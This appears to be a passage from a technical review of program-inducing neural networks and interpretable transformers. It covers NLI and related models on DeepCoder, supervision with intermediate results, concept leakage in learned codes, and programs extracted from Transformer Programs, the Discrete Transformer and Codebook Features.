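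Early in training, an encoder that has to infer the program from a few examples will often get it wrong, and an executor that receives similar codes for sorting and reversing can't learn either operation. Encoding the program's text removes the need to infer the program. It also prevents the code from storing the answer, because the program encoder never receives the input or the output.

The loss still rewards only correct outputs. NLI has no program decoder, so the latent code does not have to preserve a program's wording, and two differently written programs with the same behaviour can share a code. The code also does not need one token for each line of the program. DeepCoder's 15 operations make 225 ordered pairs, so a vocabulary of 512 could give each pair its own token if their arguments are ignored.

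The two encoders may also produce different codes for the same program. In the Latent Programmer, the latent predictor learns to output the program encoder's exact tokens. NLI's example encoder only has to find a code that makes the executor produce the right output. For a shift of eight places, it could output any of the 34 sequences of ones and twos that add up to eight, regardless of which one the program encoder used. But an executor trained only on codes from program text is not trained to handle the example encoder's mistakes. The Latent Programmer adds a loss to prepare its decoder for such mistakes, whereas NLI can correct them through search.

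### Five tests on DeepCoder

Macfarlane and colleagues trained and tested on five data splits from earlier work on a system called ExeDec. Each split holds out a different kind of program. Two of them feature the operation `Scanl1`, which moves along a list and combines each element with the running result. With addition, it turns 3 1 4 1 5 into 3 4 8 9 14.

| Test | Programs in training | Programs in the test |
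|---|---|---|
| Longer programs | One to four lines | Five lines |
| Mixed concepts | Operations from one of two groups | Operations from both groups |
| Reversed order | One group always before the other | The opposite order |
| New combinations | `Scanl1` alone or not at all | `Scanl1` with other operations |
| New functions | `Scanl1` with subtraction or minimum | `Scanl1` with addition, multiplication or maximum |

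NLI and the Latent Program Network (LPN) clearly outperformed two systems that train on ground-truth programs, the Latent Programmer and a transformer that writes programs. They were competitive with ExeDec, which trains on programs broken down into steps. This suggests that training on the program's text is not enough of an advantage to make up for a weaker design. No system solved much more than half of the tasks on any test.

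It is less clear how much the program encoder added. Macfarlane and colleagues tested NLI and the LPN with and without one, but they show the results in a bar chart without exact values and do not discuss the difference. They argue that programs can be "a powerful training signal" when the example encoder is the bottleneck. The NLI comparison also changes two things at once. The version with programs has an additional source of codes, and its executor no longer learns from the examples. Testing a version with the program encoder but without the stop-gradient would separate the effects of these changes.

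NLI, with its discrete codes, was better than the LPN, with its single continuous vector, on longer programs and on mixed concepts. The LPN was better at reversing the order of concepts and at extending what an operation can do. NLI's wide lead on all three of the simpler list tests therefore does not hold for every kind of unfamiliar program.

For the new functions, the reason may be that each step receives only one token. `Scanl1` with minimum and `Scanl1` with addition share an operation, but the token for the first has no separate part that could be swapped to make the second. NLI would have to build the new function from other steps. It could build a running maximum by negating every element, taking the running minimum and negating again, but this would use three tokens of a four-token code, leaving one for the rest of the program. There is no comparably simple way to build a running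 sum. The LPN's vectors have no fixed parts either, but it can place the vector for a new program between those for familiar ones.

NLI was trained with four token positions, but the test programs have five lines. To use one token per line, it would need a fifth position at test time. Otherwise, at least one token would have to encode two lines, and the code would no longer match the written program step by step.

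Macfarlane and colleagues do not report which tokens correspond to which DeepCoder operations. Higher accuracy would not establish this, because a model can solve a task with tokens that each combine parts of several operations. The program encoder would make the correspondence easy to test, since it produces a code for any program without a search. One could encode each operation as a one-line program, run its tokens alone on many lists, and check whether the same tokens reappear when the operation is part of a longer program. Comparing the two encoders' codes for the same program would also show whether the known programs influenced the vocabulary that NLI uses at test time.

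### Supplying the correct intermediate results

Running a known program also produces the correct result of every step, and a loss can train the network's internal states to match these results. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for arithmetic problems modulo 23 in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. The input includes the program as a list of equations, so the study tests how well a network executes a program, not whether it can infer one.

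Suppose the equations are $a = 20$, $b = 2$, $c = 6$, $d = a + b$, $e = b + c$ and $f = d \times e$. The network applies the same transformer block repeatedly, and each pass should solve one more layer of equations:

| Pass | Values that the loss checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a = 20$, $b = 2$, $c = 6$ |
| 2 | The same, and $d = 22$, $e = 8$ |
| 3 | The same, and $f = 15$ |

The last value is 15 because $22 \times 8 = 176$, which leaves a remainder of 15. If $v_i$ is the correct value of variable $i$, and $p_t(v_i)$ the probability that the network assigns to it after pass $t$, the loss for the values is

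$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{steps}} = -\sum_t \; \sum_{i \,:\, \text{depth}(i) \le t} \log p_t(v_i)$$

The continuous version feeds the vectors from one pass straight into the next. In the discrete version, the network first reduces each vector to four labels: the kind of symbol, the variable's name, the operation and the value. It picks the most probable option for each label and builds the next pass's vector from the labels alone. This is a hard code with four codebooks. An unsupervised model might mix operations and numbers in the same codebook, but here the loss determines what each codebook represents. For example, the value label 17 represents the number seventeen because training compared the network's predicted values with the true ones.

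The known results also simplify training. Training a network that picks a single token normally requires an approximate gradient or a soft mixture of tokens. Altabaa and colleagues can instead feed the correct labels into each pass during training, so no gradient has to flow back through the choice of a label.

The networks were trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. A problem counted as solved only if every variable was correct. Networks trained without intermediate results failed on all but small problems, even within the training range. Transformers that wrote out their calculations in text were nearly perfect up to 32 variables and did well up to about 40, but then their accuracy fell quickly. Networks with continuous states did well on larger problems than that, and their accuracy fell slowly as the problems grew. Networks with discrete states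 did significantly better still.

Altabaa and colleagues got near-perfect results at every size by also corrupting some values during training, so the network learned to correct its own mistakes. This took four layers per pass, while the discrete version without correction needed two. They show most of these results as curves. The one exact figure, 99.98% of the larger problems solved, is for the best of several discrete two-layer networks that differed only in their random seeds.

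Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline of the continuous version to small errors that build up from pass to pass, much as NLI fails without discrete intermediate results. The strict scoring makes any decline look steeper. A network that gets each variable right 99.9% of the time, independently, would solve 97% of problems with 32 variables but only 88% of those with 128. The scoring cannot explain why the discrete version did better, since it applied to both. They also chose the best settings for each method by its average score on the test sizes, so all the curves may be somewhat optimistic.

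The transformers that wrote out their calculations also learned from correct intermediate values in readable tokens, but still failed on problems slightly larger than those in training. Some copied the equations correctly and then made mistakes in the arithmetic. Training on correct, readable steps is therefore not enough for reliable execution, which also depends on how the network passes results from one step to the next.

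### Why examples do not settle the vocabulary

A loss on intermediate results can settle which intermediate results a model computes, which examples alone often cannot do. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this problem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They showed that if data come from two or more independent hidden factors, those factors cannot be identified from the data without further assumptions about the model and the data.

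Rotation gives a simple example. Let $a$ and $b$ be two independent hidden numbers that each follow a standard normal distribution, and define

$$u = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The new numbers $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same distribution as $a$ and $b$. A decoder that receives $u$ and $v$ can recover $a$ and $b$ and generate exactly the same data. If $a$ was the size of an object and $b$ its brightness, then $u$ and $v$ are each a mix of size and brightness. Both descriptions fit unlabelled data equally well, however much of it there is.

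The theorem concerns continuous factors, but token vocabularies can be ambiguous in a similar way. NLI's training on shifts of one to five places would be equally consistent with a second token that shifts by three instead of two:

| Shift | Tokens for one and two | Tokens for one and three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 3 |
| 5 | 1 + 2 + 2 | 1 + 1 + 3 |

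Both vocabularies have two tokens, never need more than three steps and give the right output every time. Either can express the held-out shifts of six to ten, so accuracy on unfamiliar programs would not distinguish them. NLI's stepwise executor and its penalty on using many tokens are assumptions in Locatello and colleagues' sense, and they rule out many vocabularies but neither of these two.

Adding a program encoder would not determine how the latent code divides a shift into steps. The encoder would receive the text `left_shift(x, 4)`, and tokens that shift by 2 and 2 or by 1 and 3 would both give the correct output. The losses in LEAPS have the same limitation, because they determine the decoded text and its behaviour but not what any single coordinate means. A loss on intermediate results could determine the steps. For example, if the correct list after the first step of a shift by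 three is the original list shifted by one, a token that shifts by three at once is wrong.

### Extra information in a supervised code

Training a code to contain specified information does not stop it from containing other information too. This problem is known as *concept leakage* in work on classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the species from those concepts. The species prediction can use information in the predicted concepts that their names do not cover.

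Soft codes make this easy. Suppose a DSL labels two operations as "sort", one in ascending and one in descending order, and training rewards the encoder for putting its weight on the token "sort". The encoder could give the token a weight of 0.95 for ascending order and 0.97 for descending order. If both are equally common, the average loss on the label is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(-\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.97\big) \approx 0.0409,$$

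compared with 0.0408 for a constant weight of 0.96. The hidden message costs almost nothing, yet it can lower the loss on the output by up to 0.69, the cost of guessing between two equally likely orders. A reader sees the correct label "sort" both times and has no reason to suspect that the executor has learned to distinguish them.

A hard code removes the weights that carry this hidden message. Accuracy would fall because the executor would no longer receive the order, but the fall would show that the vocabulary lacks a distinction. Replacing the predicted code with the pure, correct token tests for the message directly. If the outputs get worse even though the label was already right, the executor was relying on something besides the label. This test requires knowing the correct token, which supervision provides, while the comparison between soft and rounded codes does not.

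Hard codes can still leak information through the choice between equivalent programs. For example, 34 codes produce a shift of eight, so the choice among them can carry up to 5.1 bits unrelated to the size of the shift. If skips can go anywhere, there are more equivalent codes and the limit rises to 12.7 bits. Rewarding only one reference code would prevent this leak, but it would also penalise the encoder for producing any other correct code.

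In Altabaa and colleagues' problems, a value from 0 to 22 needs only 4.5 bits, while a continuous state consists of hundreds of numbers. The loss ensures that the state encodes the value but doesn't constrain the remaining capacity. Reducing the state to labels removes whatever else it held, and on large problems this improved accuracy. But a hard supervised code can carry only what its labels cover, and here the four labels cover everything the next pass needs. If they had left out the value, the discrete version could not have solved the problems, while the continuous version might have stored the values anyway.

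### What the supervision costs

All of these methods need someone to write a DSL or a set of equations, and they need enough programs that resemble the ones the model will face. LEAPS also needs a simulator to run its programs in. Generating DeepCoder tasks took so much computation that Macfarlane and colleagues made only 11.6 million, while ExeDec used 60 million. For ordinary video or real spreadsheets, examples are plentiful, but the true program is usually unknown.

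Whoever designs the DSL also decides which operations count as basic, and supervision can pass a poor decision on to the model. In the shift tasks, the ground-truth program for a shift of four is the single line `left_shift(x, 4)`. A loss that required one token for each such line would teach NLI five unrelated tokens for the five training shifts. Such a loss would not encourage the model to reuse a shift by one, and none of the five lines shows how to shift by eight. NLI could learn the code 231 231 231 231 476 476 because it did not have to follow the way people had written the program. If the DSL had offered only a shift by one, the same loss would have taught the token that generalises best.

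The choice of steps also matters. Altabaa and colleagues train their network to solve equations layer by layer, an order they chose because it suits a transformer. Their text-writing transformers solve one variable after another, which is equally correct. A network that follows the prescribed order is easy to check against it, but cannot find a better one.

Researchers can avoid some of these drawbacks by using the known programs only for testing. Baek and colleagues trained the Neural Theorizer without them, then used the true operations to find out what each token did. Researchers could do the same with an NLI by training it on examples alone and then comparing its tokens with DeepCoder's operations. The tokens could differ from the DSL, and the table of matches would show where.

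## Making the executing network readable as well as its code

A token's label, such as "shift left by one", summarises the effects that researchers have observed so far. In both the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) and the Neural Theorizer, the executor that produces those effects is an ordinary neural network whose computation nobody has read.

### What tests establish about untested inputs

If a token has few possible inputs, one can run it on all of them. GridWorld has one object and 100 cells, so 100 runs show everything a token does to a valid grid. NLI's lists have 20 elements, so even with ten possible values per element there are $10^{20}$ lists, too many to try.

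Suppose token 231 correctly shifts 10,000 randomly chosen lists. We can then be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 lists drawn the same way, because a higher failure rate would very likely have produced at least one failure. But we learn little about lists drawn another way, such as longer ones or ones full of repeated values. Even among lists drawn the same way, the token could always fail on some rare kind of input.

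In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) report a failure of this kind. Their network replaces each number in a short list with the number of times it occurs, so 1 5 1 2 becomes 2 1 2 1. It got every list in a random test set right, but given seven 4s, it output sixes instead of sevens. They then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 possible lists and found 42 failures, all on lists in which one number occurred six or seven times. A random test of 2,000 lists would have missed all 42 about 78% of the time.

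Lee and colleagues could explain the first failure because their networks convert into Python code. The code counted the seven 4s correctly but could only output the labels one to six, because seven was never the answer in training. A reader of the code can predict, without running it, that the network will fail on every list of seven equal numbers. The diagnosis also suggested training on more lists with large counts, and five networks retrained this way got all 335,922 lists right.

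### Transformers that convert into code

Lee and colleagues examined networks called Transformer Programs, which Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) introduced in *Learning Transformer Programs*. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its results to a shared vector, where different pieces of information overlap. A Transformer Program keeps this information in separate named variables. Each part of the network reads a few chosen variables and writes its result to a new one.

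An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, follows a matching rule such as "if this token is a 4, look for other 4s". It then either copies a value from the closest match or counts the matches. The remaining parts each read two variables and work as lookup tables. If both variables have eight possible values, the table has 64 entries, which can all go into the code.

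Friedman and colleagues train the rules and the choice of variables with Gumbel-Softmax, then make every choice discrete. They convert the resulting network to Python by fixed rules, so the program does exactly what the discrete network does.

Each of these networks learns a single task, and its program is in the weights rather than in a latent code inferred from examples. A readable executor for NLI would have to carry out many different operations and take a token as one of its inputs, which would probably make it harder to train.

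### The Discrete Transformer

Lookup tables only work for variables with a few possible values. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with arithmetic in a network called the Discrete Transformer, which can also handle quantities such as heights and speeds.

At each position in the sequence, the network keeps a list of separate numbers, $h = (x_1, \ldots, x_N)$. The list starts with the input, and every later part of the network appends one number without changing the others. To choose its inputs, a part uses a learned table of scores $W$:

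$$u = S(W, \tau)\, h$$

As in Gumbel-Softmax, the function $S$ turns each row of scores into weights that depend on the temperature $\tau$. By the end of training, each element of $u$ should be a single variable.

Attention heads only move numbers. A head scores the current and earlier positions using one variable from the current position, one from each candidate position, and the distance between them. It then copies a number from the position it selects:

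$$o = S(a, \tau)^\top v$$

Here $a$ contains the scores and $v$ contains the numbers the head could copy. Once all the weight is on one position, $o$ is an exact copy of the number at that position.

Each arithmetic unit is a small, shallow neural network that normally takes two numbers and returns one. The final output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1, much as in NLI. It also shifts gradually from Gumbel-Softmax to a version of Sparsemax, a function similar to softmax that can give an option a weight of exactly zero.

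### Extracting the program

Zhang and colleagues extract code from the heads and the units in different ways. For each head, they test on validation data whether it copies from a fixed distance, such as one place back, or copies the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. Some heads matched neither pattern, but on these tasks they had no meaningful effect on the output.

For each unit, they record pairs of inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to search automatically for a short formula that fits them. The search tool, PySR, repeatedly modifies and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the better ones. Limiting a unit to two inputs makes this search much easier.

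They then work backwards from the output. They drop variables whose weights are close to zero and replace each remaining variable with the formula or copying rule that produced it, until only the original inputs are left.

This process is approximate, unlike the conversion of a Transformer Program. PySR fits each formula to a unit's behaviour on validation data, so the formula may not match the unit on other inputs. One can avoid relying on this match by running the extracted program and discarding the network.

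### Checking the parity program

In one task, the input is a sequence of zeros and ones. The correct output is 1 if exactly one of the current bit $x$ and the previous bit $y$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The extracted program copies the previous bit and then calculates

$$V = 3.57\,(y - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61, \qquad \text{output} = -0.56\,V + 0.17x + 0.17y .$$

These coefficients look arbitrary, but multiplying out gives about $0.99x + 0.99y - 2.00xy + 0.01$. Zhang and colleagues simplify the program to $x + y - 2xy$, which we can check on all four possible inputs:

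| $x$ | $y$ | Correct output | $x + y - 2xy$ | Program as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | −0.01 |

The small errors in the last column come from rounding the printed coefficients. With the full coefficients, the typical error was about a millionth.

Four checks are enough for a sequence of any length, because the code shows that each output depends only on the current and previous bits. Testing could not establish this for a network without readable code. The formula gives −1 for $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, so the program calculates parity only for zeros and ones.

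A less obvious limit is that the program for running totals appears to work only with ten inputs. It adds the latest number in the sequence to the number nine places before it. If the training sequences consist of ten inputs followed by ten running totals, these two numbers are the previous total and the next input to add. With 20 inputs, the next input would be 19 places back, so the program would add the wrong number. Accuracy on sequences with ten inputs doesn't reveal this problem, but a reader can find it in one line of code.

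Different computations can also produce the same behaviour. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally uses a unit to calculate $y + \max(0, x - y)$. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the units, a head learned to select the larger number and copy it. Both networks fit the label "maximum", so only the extracted code shows which computation each one uses.

### Which programs the method recovered

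The benchmark has 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and the extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of them. On the other four, accuracy was 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for balanced parentheses, 0.67 for `div_3`, which divides a binary number by three, and 0.02 for `magnetic`, which simulates motion in a magnetic field. On another five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, the typical error was below 0.01.

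On `div_3` and `magnetic`, the networks themselves had not learned the task. Their mean squared errors in training were 0.22 and 112, while all but two of the other tasks had errors below 0.001. Better formulas for the units would therefore not have fixed these two programs.

The set of tasks also favours the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules don't reduce to a fixed-size formula of ordinary operations. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, solves 21 of the 24 whole-number tasks perfectly, but it can't handle the continuous ones.

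### The cost in expressive capacity

Zhang and colleagues say they intentionally traded expressivity for interpretability. Because each unit takes only two inputs, a calculation on many numbers has to be done in stages. For example, combining 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds, whereas an ordinary attention head can average them all in one layer. If each step depends on the result of the one before, the number of layers may have to grow with the length of the sequence.

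The running totals avoid this problem because the network writes its outputs one at a time and can read them back. The previous total is already the sum of all the earlier inputs, so one layer is enough. NLI's executor similarly gets extra depth by running again on its own result.

Allowing more inputs per unit helps some tasks and harms others. Units with two inputs failed on the parity of the last three bits, with a typical error of 0.47, while units with three inputs solved it almost exactly. But going from two inputs to four increased the error on adding numbers modulo 3 from 0.0003 to 0.003, probably because PySR has more possible formulas to search.

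The network may have failed on three bits because training did not find a solution, rather than because it could not express one. It had two layers, so it could have calculated the parity of two bits and then combined the result with the third.

A larger network also tends to produce longer code. The parity program had 25 lines with one layer, one head and one unit. It grew to 85 lines with four layers, each with four heads and four units, because several parts learned to do the same thing. A penalty on the output weights reduced the longer program to 42 lines.

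### Accuracy compared with ordinary transformers

Zhang and colleagues compare the Discrete Transformer only with MIPS, so their results do not show how much accuracy it loses relative to an ordinary transformer. The two earlier papers on Transformer Programs do include a comparison with ordinary transformers.

Friedman and colleagues' models got more than 99% of individual outputs right on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing and sorting short sequences. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. When sequences had up to 16 elements with 16 possible values each, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case.

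The main problem seems to be training rather than expressive capacity. A Transformer Program needs only two layers to reverse a sequence, but a two-layer network trained from a random start reached an accuracy of about 24%. With the choice of variables and the attention rules set by hand and the rest trained, two runs out of three reached 99.9% and the other reached 80.8%. The correct program therefore existed, but training rarely found the attention rules on its own.

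*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) introduced more flexible attention and the gradual shift to Sparsemax that the Discrete Transformer later adopted. On ordering the elements of a list by frequency, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. The paper also reports that its programs sorted longer sequences better than ordinary transformers did. This conflicts with the earlier results, perhaps because the ordinary transformers in the two papers were not equally well trained.

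Both papers also tested language tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for named entities, where it gives F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Each readable model should be compared with the ordinary transformer from the same paper.

| Task | Ordinary (2023) | Transformer Program | Ordinary (2025) | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding named entities | 70.5 | 76.1 | 66.6 | 75.1 |
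| Type of question | 88.6 | 85.6 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Movie reviews | 77.2 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.3 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| News topic | 91.7 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 90.0 |

The readable models scored at most three points below ordinary transformers and sometimes scored higher. However, they were small transformers without language-model pretraining, and some of the tasks hardly require a transformer. Friedman and colleagues also tested a classifier that ignores word order, which scored 77.8 on movie reviews and 92.6 on subjectivity, slightly above their ordinary transformer.

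Lee and colleagues also warn that counting individual outputs can make a model look much better than it is. A Transformer Program for frequency ranking got 82.9% of its outputs right, but only 16.5% of its complete answers. Results also vary a lot between training runs, with complete-answer accuracy ranging from 32.0% to 97.5% on a task that counts how many numbers share the same frequency. Lee and colleagues' own implementation of the adaptive version got an average of 65.0% of outputs right on frequency ranking, compared with 81.8% for the original method.

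### Readable lines in a program nobody understands

Python code is easy to follow only when it is short. Lee and colleagues examined programs for frequency ranking that had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned parts. They could explain particular mistakes but could not work out the complete algorithm.

For the list 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the correct ranking is 4 3 1, but the program returned 4 4 1. One of its parts had correctly counted four 4s. The program multiplies this count by learned weights and adds the results to the scores of the possible answers. For the second place in the ranking, the scores were:

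| | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Contribution of the count | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the program would have preferred the correct answer, 3, to 4. Someone who read only the counting code would correctly conclude that it counts 4s, but would not expect it to cause this mistake. The meaning of one part of a program can be clear even when its role in the whole is not, and the same is true of a token.

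Software can check such a program even if nobody understands it. Lee and colleagues used a solver, which searches for an input that breaks the task's rules and can prove that none exists within a given length. The computation required rises quickly with length. For the task of counting shared frequencies, the solver took about 100 minutes for sequences of seven tokens, including a start marker, and did not finish within eight hours for sequences of eight tokens. They then ran the program on all 279,936 sequences of eight tokens and found no errors. Testing every input works equally well for a network without readable code.

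### Codes inside an existing language model

*Codebook Features* is less restrictive. It inserts codebooks into the layers of a trained transformer. At each codebook, the model compares its activation vector with up to 20,000 learned vectors, called codes, and passes on only the sum of the $k$ most similar ones. Further training then adapts the model to this restriction. A reader can see which codes are active between layers, but the layers are still ordinary neural networks.

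The researchers first tested the method on sequences from a finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states. Theirs had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and from each state it moved at random to one of ten others. A small transformer received the sequence digit by digit and had to learn which moves were allowed. The table shows how often the transformer's moves were valid.

| Codebooks | Active codes in each | Valid moves |
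|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 128 | 95.8% |

The researchers analysed the model in the third row, which is the easiest to read but made by far the most mistakes. Many of its codes corresponded to particular states. When such a code was active, the model was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron.

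To test whether the codes also controlled the model's predictions, they replaced the codes for the current state with those for another state, ran the rest of the network, and compared its prediction with the one it normally makes in the other state. Across 500 random cases, swapping the codes in the feed-forward layers shifted the prediction almost entirely to the new state. Swapping codes in a single feed-forward layer, or only in the attention layers, had much less effect. Several layers therefore store the same information, so changing one code can make it seem unimportant when it isn't.

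The method also makes language models somewhat less accurate. Without codebooks, a model with 410 million parameters correctly predicted the next token of Wikipedia text 50.5% of the time. With eight active codes in each attention codebook, its accuracy fell to 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 active codes, accuracy was 48.4%, but a reader has eight times as many codes to interpret at each codebook.

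Codes in this model could also change the topic of its text. The researchers found codes that were active throughout articles on football and switched them on while the model generated text. The share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they replaced one active code in each of the relevant codebooks, and to 95% when they replaced all the active codes in those codebooks. The researchers detected the topic by searching for words such as "football", "stadium" and "league", so these figures show that the codes influenced word choice but don't rule out other effects.
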